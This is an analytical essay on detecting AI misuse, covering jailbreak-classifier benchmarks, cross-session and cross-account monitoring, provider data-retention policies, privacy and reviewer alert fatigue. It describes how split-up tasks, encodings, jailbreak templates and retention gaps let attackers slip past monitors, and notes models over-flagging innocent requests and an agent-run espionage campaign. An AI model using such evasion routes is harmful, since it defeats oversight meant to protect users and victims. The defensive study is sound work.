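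Anomaly detection works best on measurable facts about a conversation, such as requests per hour, time of day or an abrupt change of subject. It can reveal a stolen account, because the thief uses it differently from the owner, or a kind of misuse that nobody has described yet. It does poorly with an account opened to commit fraud, because there is no earlier legitimate use to compare against and, after a few weeks, fraud is the account's normal behaviour.

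A provider can compare such an account with other users instead, but people use chatbots for so many purposes that unusual use is weak evidence of misuse. A student starting a thesis on poisons, for example, changes subject as abruptly as someone planning a poisoning. Denning's hypothesis was more plausible for the computers of the 1980s, on which a clerk or a programmer ran a fairly steady set of commands.

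A general language model prompted to act as the classifier needs neither an exact match nor a profile of normal use. Its performance depends on how well it interprets the text.

### How well commercial detectors recognise harmful prompts

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares this approach with specialised products that companies can add to their chatbots. Its evaluation, BELLS, covers five such products and six general language models. The researchers simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

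The test began with 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful ones. The harmful prompts covered eleven subjects, from harassment to weapons of mass destruction, with 30 prompts each. The researchers then produced more than 5,000 further versions by applying known jailbreaks. This let them check separately whether a system detected harmful content and whether it detected a jailbreak. The table gives some of the results.

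| System | Type | Harmful prompts flagged when asked directly | Harmful prompts flagged inside a jailbreak | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General model | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised, built on GPT-3.5 | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
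| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's own summary table appears to have the headings for direct and jailbreak prompts the wrong way round. The order here agrees with its breakdown by subject.)

LLM Guard flagged about 80% of harmful prompts inside a jailbreak and almost none of the same kind of prompts without one. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are products for detecting jailbreaks, so judging them on plain questions about bombs is a little unfair, but Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a real filter has to deal with both. More tellingly, LLM Guard missed every prompt disguised with certain simple text encodings, although it did well on more sophisticated jailbreaks. It had learned to recognize only familiar attacks, which is the usual weakness of detection by signatures.

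The researchers add in a blog post about the work, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, that specialised systems flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard's false positive rate of zero does not reflect this because the researchers calculated that rate only on plain harmless prompts.

The overall BELLS score can also be misleading. It is ¼D + ¼J + ½(1 − F), where D and J are the detection rates for direct and jailbreak prompts and F is the false positive rate. A system that never flagged anything would score 0.50, and LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly all direct prompts.

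General models did clearly better overall, but the test probably overstates their advantage. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have benefited from having helped label the prompts. The harmless prompts were also very easy, such as a question about whether the chatbot likes going to the movies. A commenter on the blog post argued that general models tend to see far-fetched dangers in innocent requests, and that these prompts were too mild to reveal this tendency. The commenter also objected that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles a provider's computing costs. The researchers replied by suggesting a smaller model as the monitor, which they guessed would add about 10%, but they had not tested this.

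Another commenter argued that jailbreak detectors are useful for a more limited job. If the model already refuses plain harmful requests, a detector only needs to find people trying to get around the refusals, and a provider that reviews conversations offline can respond quickly when it finds one. On this view, flagging the hot chocolate request is useful because few ordinary users wrap their questions in jailbreaks. The researchers answered that fiction writers sometimes use similar prompts. That is a good reason not to block every flagged prompt, but a reviewer can tell a novelist from someone testing a new attack by reading the rest of the account's history.

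BELLS also found that models sometimes answer questions they would classify as harmful, or refuse ones they would classify as harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did one or the other on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large did on more than half. A separate check can therefore find some misuse that the model let through, even if the same model does the checking.

The largest gap in BELLS is that the researchers had no access to the monitors that companies such as Anthropic run internally, so the results do not show whether those monitors are better or worse than the commercial products. The tests, run in January and February 2025, also used only single prompts, so they do not measure how well a detector can follow a user over time.

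Newer evaluations fill some of these gaps. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested 24 systems on 1,400 prompts and 23 systems on prompt-answer pairs, and recorded the delay and price of each check as well as its accuracy. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests detectors on several kinds of media, two of the three best systems were again general models. The general model MiMo-V2.5 had the highest overall score, 91.9. The best specialised system, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0.

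Independent tests of commercial services are still rare. *SITO* (2026) examined a service that screens messages for fraud and child exploitation. The vendor's published figures were for a different version of the product, came mostly from tests written under the same direction as its training data, and did not include a false positive rate for harmless text.

### Following a task over sessions and accounts

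Even a detector that judges each message perfectly will miss a harmful task split into parts that are harmless alone. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's history helps to detect such tasks. They had a model break biology and cybersecurity questions into smaller requests. Some were questions that safety-trained models refuse, and others were similar questions that the models answer. The detector had to identify which requests came from the refused questions.

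They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reached only 0.60 on single requests. Training it on examples from the same test raised this to 0.76, but a real provider would rarely have such examples.

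The researchers then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and gave them to a model to read together. With this history, the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so history seems to help most when a capable model interprets it. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because on a busy account ordinary requests soon push out older evidence. However, having many harmless requests in the history raised the false positive rate of every classifier they tested.

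Isak and Dressman track the help a user has received instead of how suspicious the requests sound. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads only the AI's answers and marks which components they supplied. If vⱼ is the list of marks for session j, with a 1 for each component supplied and a 0 for each one missing, the account's total after n sessions is

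V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

so a component counts once the user has received it in any session. The system flags the account when V contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests do not change the total, and a false explanation in the prompt does not affect it directly.

On 336 test histories, a detector that examined each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but found only 44.6% of the attacks. A method that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions found 72.0%, and Isak and Dressman's system found 75.0%, both with a precision of about 95%. Nearly all the improvement came from looking across sessions. In a test of this size, the difference between the two cross-session methods is only a few attacks.

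A provider would probably get worse results in practice. The researchers tested only two kinds of harm and used a balanced mix of harmful and harmless cases, whereas misuse is rare in real traffic. They took the harmless cases from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. A security company that runs practice phishing campaigns for its clients would collect many of the same components as a criminal, and the test does not show how often the system would flag such a company. Isak and Dressman also point out that their list of components, like signatures in general, covers only attacks that an expert has already thought of.

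Both studies assume that the provider can tie all of a person's requests to one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and looks for related activity across accounts. The system first gives each new request a suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a group of similar conversations from any account. When a group accumulates enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they form a single attack. The system is fast enough for live use because it compares each request with a summary of every group instead of with every past conversation. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

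In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor that examined each conversation on its own caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider has far more harmless traffic than the simulation had. A detection rate also does not show whether attacks were flagged early enough to matter. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) scores this separately.

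The system was also unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers attacked it for two months and often reused variants of the same jailbreak under new user IDs, so the system grouped those attempts together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but the chance of a flag did not keep rising in the same way as a single conversation got longer. The system refuses live requests, but a provider could apply the same grouping to stored conversations.

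### What marked the most dangerous accounts

Investigators who find many malicious accounts have to decide which to examine first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to classify. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, recording 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

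Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Guru and colleagues added these ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim. An investigator would want to see that account before a victim appears.

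Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and almost as many used it to disguise files or code, so neither activity helped much to identify the most dangerous users. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords from a compromised system and installing hidden remote controls on web servers were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

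Several signs that investigators traditionally rely on were poor guides to risk. A user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Whether someone used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent made no measurable difference.

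The account behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack and choose the next steps itself. A system that looks for accounts using unusually many techniques could miss such an account, and ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation. Anthropic is developing new signals to detect it.

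Some of these findings partly reflect how the researchers built the score. They gave lateral movement and password theft some of the highest risk weights, so accounts that did either were bound to score higher. The low correlations for skill and breadth are more informative, especially since the researchers removed skill from the score before testing how the two were correlated. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think more users are attempting live attacks, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

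The study contains no innocent users, because Anthropic had already banned every account in it. Professional penetration testers also move from machine to machine inside a network, with the owner's permission, and the study has no data on how often they would resemble the 54 accounts. Its markers can help an investigator choose which known attackers to pursue first, but they are much less reliable as grounds for suspecting a user.

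## What detection must record, and who holds the records

A classifier that checks a single request can discard the text after classifying it, but a provider can compare today's request with last week's only if it has kept some record of last week's. Similarly, a simple firewall can check a packet without storing it, but an intrusion detection system that looks for patterns over several days needs logs. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. This arrangement rules out ordinary offline monitoring, and in 2026 it brought Anthropic into conflict with some of its largest customers.

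### What a provider needs to keep

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on how a user preparing an attack might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier with no memory evaluates each variation without taking the earlier ones into account.

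Attackers' AI agents can keep records even when the provider does not. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

A provider can detect some misuse without keeping the full text of conversations. Isak and Dressman's system carries forward only a record of which components a user has received. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which should be enough to notice an account that triggers the same classifier 200 times. Those results are much less useful when every part of a task looks harmless, because every result is then a pass. With the full text, the provider can run a better detector later, and a reviewer can check whether a flag was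 wrong.

### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and other models of similar ability for 30 days. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations that had arranged for zero data retention.

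Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of these organisations, especially those in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use under the rule. A company that gives another vendor custody of sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many of the organisations also operate under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff, unlike Anthropic's, have the training and clearance to review this material. The customers generally accepted the security argument for monitoring, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that they objected only to who did the reviewing.

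Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but did not argue for 30 days in particular. Under a 30-day limit, an attacker who waits 31 days between steps never has two steps in the record at once. Keeping data longer would catch slower attackers, but it would also expose more innocent conversations to theft or legal demands.

Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company acknowledged that the rule posed a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

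### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the customer keeps the content. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI the conversations in an appeal.

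OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 22, and its data guide now refers customers to the technical white paper the company had promised for that month. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an account of the setup instructions by the consultancy Convective, explains how the storage works. When a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. The customer must keep the record for 30 days, after which it expires. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are. If the customer has switched on its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot unlock the records with its key alone.

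Saving only some interactions exposes less data, but it could lose the early steps of an attack, and the system can only find patterns in what it has saved. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps, none suspicious enough for a classifier to refer, and the system saves one interaction in ten at random. It would then save two or more of the five steps only about 8% of the time. A more sensitive classifier would save more of the attack.

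According to its data guide, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, which warns a customer who is misusing the models. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review under every data retention arrangement.

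### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside its new Fable 5.1 model. The Stack noted that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The main change is that they can store it in their own cloud accounts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the company as backing away from its rule.

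Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords and keys. They send the customer's security team a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers, and the team looks up the conversations itself. Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review by Anthropic. The table compares the version with all three options on to OpenAI's system for customers with zero data retention.

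| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Customer can add a key that OpenAI lacks | Customer |
| What the automated system reads | Each request as it arrives, then saved interactions together | Each request as it arrives, then a rolling window of traffic |
| What signal leaves | Full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case to the customer |
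| Who reviews a flag | Customer; OpenAI sees content only if the customer shares it | Customer |
| Who can act on it | Customer and OpenAI | Customer |

The last row shows the most important difference. In August, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert (quoted in CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Under Anthropic's September design, the customer holds both. Anthropic can still block individual requests, but its announcement mentions no signal that would alert its staff to a pattern across requests.

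Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was entirely workable but would be difficult to verify.

### The months before the new system was ready

Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready for them. Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that the public beta came twelve weeks after the announcement. Support for customers who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud was still to come.

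In the meantime, these customers had only the checks on single requests, which Anthropic had described in August as insufficient. If someone spread an attack over many requests during those weeks, Anthropic cannot search for it now because it did not keep the text.

The risk may have been modest, because the exemption covered organisations that Anthropic had approved, many of which probably have their own security teams, and the live classifiers still worked. But Anthropic had argued for retention partly because business customers' passwords and keys get stolen, and a thief who uses an exempt customer's key gets the exemption too. Anthropic either overstated the need for retention in August or accepted a risk in September that it considered serious. The second is plausible, given the commercial pressure that Anthropic had predicted.

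### When the misuse comes from inside the customer

Review by the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's API key, the bank's security staff know which employees and programs should be using it, and they can cancel it immediately. They can also tell whether an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, because they know what the instructions were. A single dishonest employee is harder to catch, but large companies already monitor their staff for this and can have someone outside the employee's team review any flagged activity.

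The arrangement fails when whoever is misusing the model also controls the review. In a company of five people, the administrator who receives the alerts may also be the person writing malware. A front company set up by criminals could ignore every Safety Case. Companies that build a model into their own products have a milder conflict of interest, since a flag may concern one of their paying customers.

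OpenAI's design is better for these cases because OpenAI can suspend an account whose owner does not act. But it has to decide without seeing the evidence. A penetration testing company and a criminal gang might both produce a series of severe cyber alerts, and the company might have to reveal confidential client work to clear itself.

Both providers decide which organisations are eligible, and this should keep out some front companies. That is a reasonable basis for trusting a large bank to investigate its own staff, but it would be a poor one for letting every small business with an account do the same.

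### Patterns that cross from one customer to another

Suppose three customers each generate a severe cyber alert in the same week. One attacker may have stolen keys from all three, or three security teams may have been testing their own networks. The category and severity would be the same in both cases, so a provider needs details such as the wording of a jailbreak or the address of a target to tell them apart. The system built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues links related conversations by comparing their meaning, which a category and severity don't capture.

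An automated system could compare several customers' content and still release only a label. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that require monitoring over time, but does not say in its announcement whether its system compares one customer's records with another's. Customers who want their data kept separate might object to such comparisons.

Under Anthropic's design, Pogorelec reports, the cloud company runs the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, and the data never leaves that company's environment. If an attacker used stolen keys on both services, each company would have only part of the pattern.

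The provider also learns less from the misuse it catches. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts depended on detailed knowledge of what the users had done. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not use them to train classifiers. If an attacker invents a new jailbreak through one customer's account, the provider may not be able to protect its other customers unless that customer shares what happened.

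### The privacy objection

A provider that monitors all its traffic mostly monitors innocent people. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and some may stop asking if they know that a system stores and compares their conversations. This privacy objection is much stronger against comparing conversations than against checking a single request. The model has to process a prompt to answer it, so one more automated check reveals little, but a month of linked conversations can form a profile of someone's life.

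Stored conversations can also serve purposes unrelated to safety. In a copyright lawsuit involving the New York Times, a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The provider can change what its detectors look for, so a system built to find weapons research could search the same records for political dissent if a government demanded it.

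Thieves also want the records. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million bait prompts. Dragos discovered breaches at three providers, and someone tried stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel, whose employer sells tools for protecting such keys, concludes that zero data retention is "a promise, not a control". The experiment is a reason to keep fewer records, but it also suggests that a provider's promise to keep none is not enough to protect a customer.

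Defenders of monitoring reply that a program reading a conversation exposes less than a person reading it. If the program wrongly flags a conversation about a user's illness, the provider learns only a category and a severity, and no stranger reads the details. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by an OpenAI engineer, Tetali argues that technical guarantees can be stronger than a written policy. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running there. Together they could let customers verify that a monitor releases only a label.

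This answers the fear of curious employees well. If the customer also holds the records and the keys, a thief or a court that obtains the provider's files gets much less. But it does little for an innocent user who loses an account to an automated mistake and may have to give up the conversation's privacy to appeal. Tetali lists appeals among the remaining challenges, along with software updates, which could change what a monitor looks for after a customer has checked it.

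A provider could instead keep no records, but it would then have to judge each request alone. It would either block more legitimate dual-use work or miss more attacks spread over many requests. For an organisation with its own security staff, storing the records under its own control is a better compromise.

Individuals do not have that option. According to Axios, OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible businesses and developers, and free and personal ChatGPT accounts keep their existing data settings. Anthropic also still stores conversations from its consumer plans.

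## False alarms and the workload of reviewers

When misuse is rare, most of the conversations a detector flags for human reviewers may be harmless, even if the detector is good. Axelsson calculated how serious this problem is for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and the same calculation applies to AI misuse.

### Why most alarms are false

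Suppose that a provider handles N conversations and that a share b of them, the base rate, is harmful. A detector with detection rate d flags bdN of the harmful conversations. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags (1 − b)fN of the harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

People judging such cases by intuition tend to overlook the base rate, b, which is the fallacy in Axelsson's title. In his example, a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

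A hypothetical AI service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones. The table shows how much work the detector creates at different false positive rates if each alarm takes ten minutes to review.

| False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% | about 16,700 |
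| 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% | about 1,700 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% | about 180 |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | 50% | about 33 |

With eight-hour shifts, the provider would need about 2,100 reviewers at work every day in the first case and 23 in the third. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one real alarm. As a rule of thumb, half of all alarms are real only when the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate, here one in 100,000. Axelsson found a similar requirement for a small network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. Even if the detector missed nothing, its false positive rate had to be one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Most of the detectors he compared had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times higher.

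Published results on detecting AI misuse look much less impressive after this correction. In the BELLS test, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. On the invented service, that would mean about 150,000 false alarms a day even if every conversation contained only one prompt. Isak and Dressman's system for following a task across sessions had a precision of about 95% on a balanced mix of attacks and harmless histories. If half of the histories were attacks, its false positive rate was about 4%. At that rate, if one account in 10,000 were carrying out an attack, only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

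A false positive rate also means little without a unit. Axelsson counted groups of ten log entries, and a provider could count messages, conversations or accounts. If a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of conversations, and its errors are independent, an innocent customer with 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the errors cluster, because some innocent customers, such as crime novelists, set off the classifier repeatedly.

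Ten minutes may be too short. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a security vendor's guide, cites a survey in which teams took 56 to 70 minutes on average to assess an alert. If each alert took an hour, even the detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would need about 140 reviewers.

### Alert fatigue in security teams

People who must review many alarms, most of them false, become less attentive and less accurate. Security specialists call this alert fatigue. Axelsson expected most operators to lose faith in a detector by the time half of its alarms were false. He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection. He also mentioned old advice for burglars to attack an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

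In many security teams, far fewer than half of alerts are real. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people at seven such centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and 2 disagreed. Among the respondents who gave figures, one said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated were real, and another said 50 in 200.

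The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team still had to look at all these false alarms. It is not a measured rate for the industry. The participants were not a random sample, and most interviewees worked for security companies.

Many of these false alarms are what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts could not switch the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

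AI providers face the same problem with dual-use requests. A better classifier won't remove an alarm about a penetration tester's exploit, because the text doesn't show whether the tester has permission. Several interviewed analysts said that knowing the customer's environment was essential to judging an alarm. An analyst can often ask the customer whether something has changed on the network, but a reviewer at an AI company usually has only the conversation and the account's history.

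Incentives can make the problem worse. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on doubtful alarms because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. An AI provider that fears headlines about a missed attack has a similar reason to make its detectors too sensitive.

In the SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), Fuchs estimates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each one ten minutes. He reports that two-thirds of security teams cannot keep up and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. The paper argues for adding AI to these teams and was sponsored by a company called TandemTrace, so its choice of figures may not be neutral, although readers can check the arithmetic behind the 94 analysts themselves.

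To cope, overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity and rely too much on the scores their tools assign, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research. Skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. A 2025 review in *ACM Computing Surveys* by Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri, Nepal and Paris covers the causes of alert fatigue and the remedies that researchers and companies have tried. *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, a page by CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the review, says that analysts often ignore much of what their AI systems present to them.

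Even analysts who do look at an alarm make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm was real in 83% of cases, but could rarely give a correct reason. Because the study covered 12 people at one centre, the 83% is only a rough guide to how accurate other reviewers would be.

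### The ignored alarms at Target

A breach at the American retailer Target in 2013 is the best-known case of a security team that received an alarm and did nothing. The attackers entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and installed software on the tills that copied customers' card details. On November 30, they installed more software to move the data out of the company. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, says that Target's FireEye malware detection system raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of this software. Target's antivirus program had also detected malicious behaviour around November 28 on the server flagged in those alerts.

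After the first FireEye alerts, Target had about two days to respond before the thieves began moving stolen data out of its network on December 2. Its officials later testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on December 12. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

Alahmadi and colleagues add that a security team in Bangalore noticed an alarm and passed it to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned this function off. The researchers consider this a common choice, because analysts who see many false alarms do not trust a machine to respond to alarms when acting on a false one could disrupt the business.

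The Target case shows that good detection can fail when no one responds, but it is weaker evidence that alert fatigue was the reason. Vectra AI's guide presents it as a textbook example of alert fatigue. The Senate staff were more careful, noting that the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" and that employees might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The staff relied on press reports and outside analyses, and did not establish how many alerts the team was receiving or why it ignored these.

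### Adding a second stage of review

The usual way to reduce the load is to put a second, more careful check between the detector and the human reviewers. The odds formula used earlier for the romance scammer shows why this works. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, a flag raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

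Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. It multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by another 95. Of the 100,000 or so alarms in the first row of the table, about 94 real and 1,000 false ones remain, and the review takes about 180 hours instead of 16,700. However, the check also discards five real alarms, so nobody will read those harmful conversations. Four successive checks that each keep 95% of the real alarms would together lose almost a fifth of them.

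The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If both mistake the manuscript of a thriller for a real plot, the second check does not help with thrillers. If it kept 40% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would have about 40,000 to read each day, which would take 6,700 hours.

AI models are an obvious choice as reviewers because they can read a whole conversation in seconds and never get bored. OpenAI already combines classifiers, reasoning models and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The main doubt is that a model trained on similar data to the classifier's may find the same innocent requests suspicious and miss the same disguised ones. The user may also have written part of the conversation to mislead whichever model reads it.

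Two reviewers' errors need not overlap completely. For instance, Google's combination of a probe and a language model seemed to make fewer errors than either alone. The second reviewer's errors will probably be more independent of the first's if the provider gives it new information, such as the account's history or payment records, than if another model just rereads the same text.

The same formula applies to human reviewers, who are also a stage in this process. The detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% produces 99 real and about 1,000 false alarms a day. If reviewers judged 83% of both kinds correctly, as the employees in Moosmann and colleagues' study did, they would confirm 82 of the real alarms and 170 of the false ones. Two-thirds of the accounts they banned would belong to innocent people. Investigators who work on a case for days should do much better, but human review does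 not by itself make a ban reliable.

CSIRO researchers propose dividing alerts by difficulty. AI would handle routine alerts alone, help experts decide on harder ones, and work with them to explore new kinds of threat. The researchers report that this approach did significantly better than ordinary automation in their experiments. However, the alerts must first be sorted, and if a harder one were confidently misclassified as routine, no person would see it.

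### Grouping and ranking alarms

A provider can also keep all the alarms and change the order in which people read them. Security teams do this with risk-based alerting, which raises the priority of an alert when other alerts concern the same computer or user. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first systematic test of this method, on eight collections of alerts.

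They scored each alert using the severity assigned by the detection rule, how many alerts had occurred close together on the same machine or account, how many different rules had triggered those alerts, how rare that type of alert was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. The combined score reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. They set the weights for each collection using the other seven, so they did not test the method on the data they had used to tune it.

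The hardest collection contained 44 real alerts and 9,142 false ones. Analysts who read only the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of the real ones if the alerts were ranked by the combined score, and about 29 if they were ranked by severity. In another collection, with 51 real alerts, the top 10% included 50 of them when ranked by the combined score and fewer than 8 when ranked by severity.

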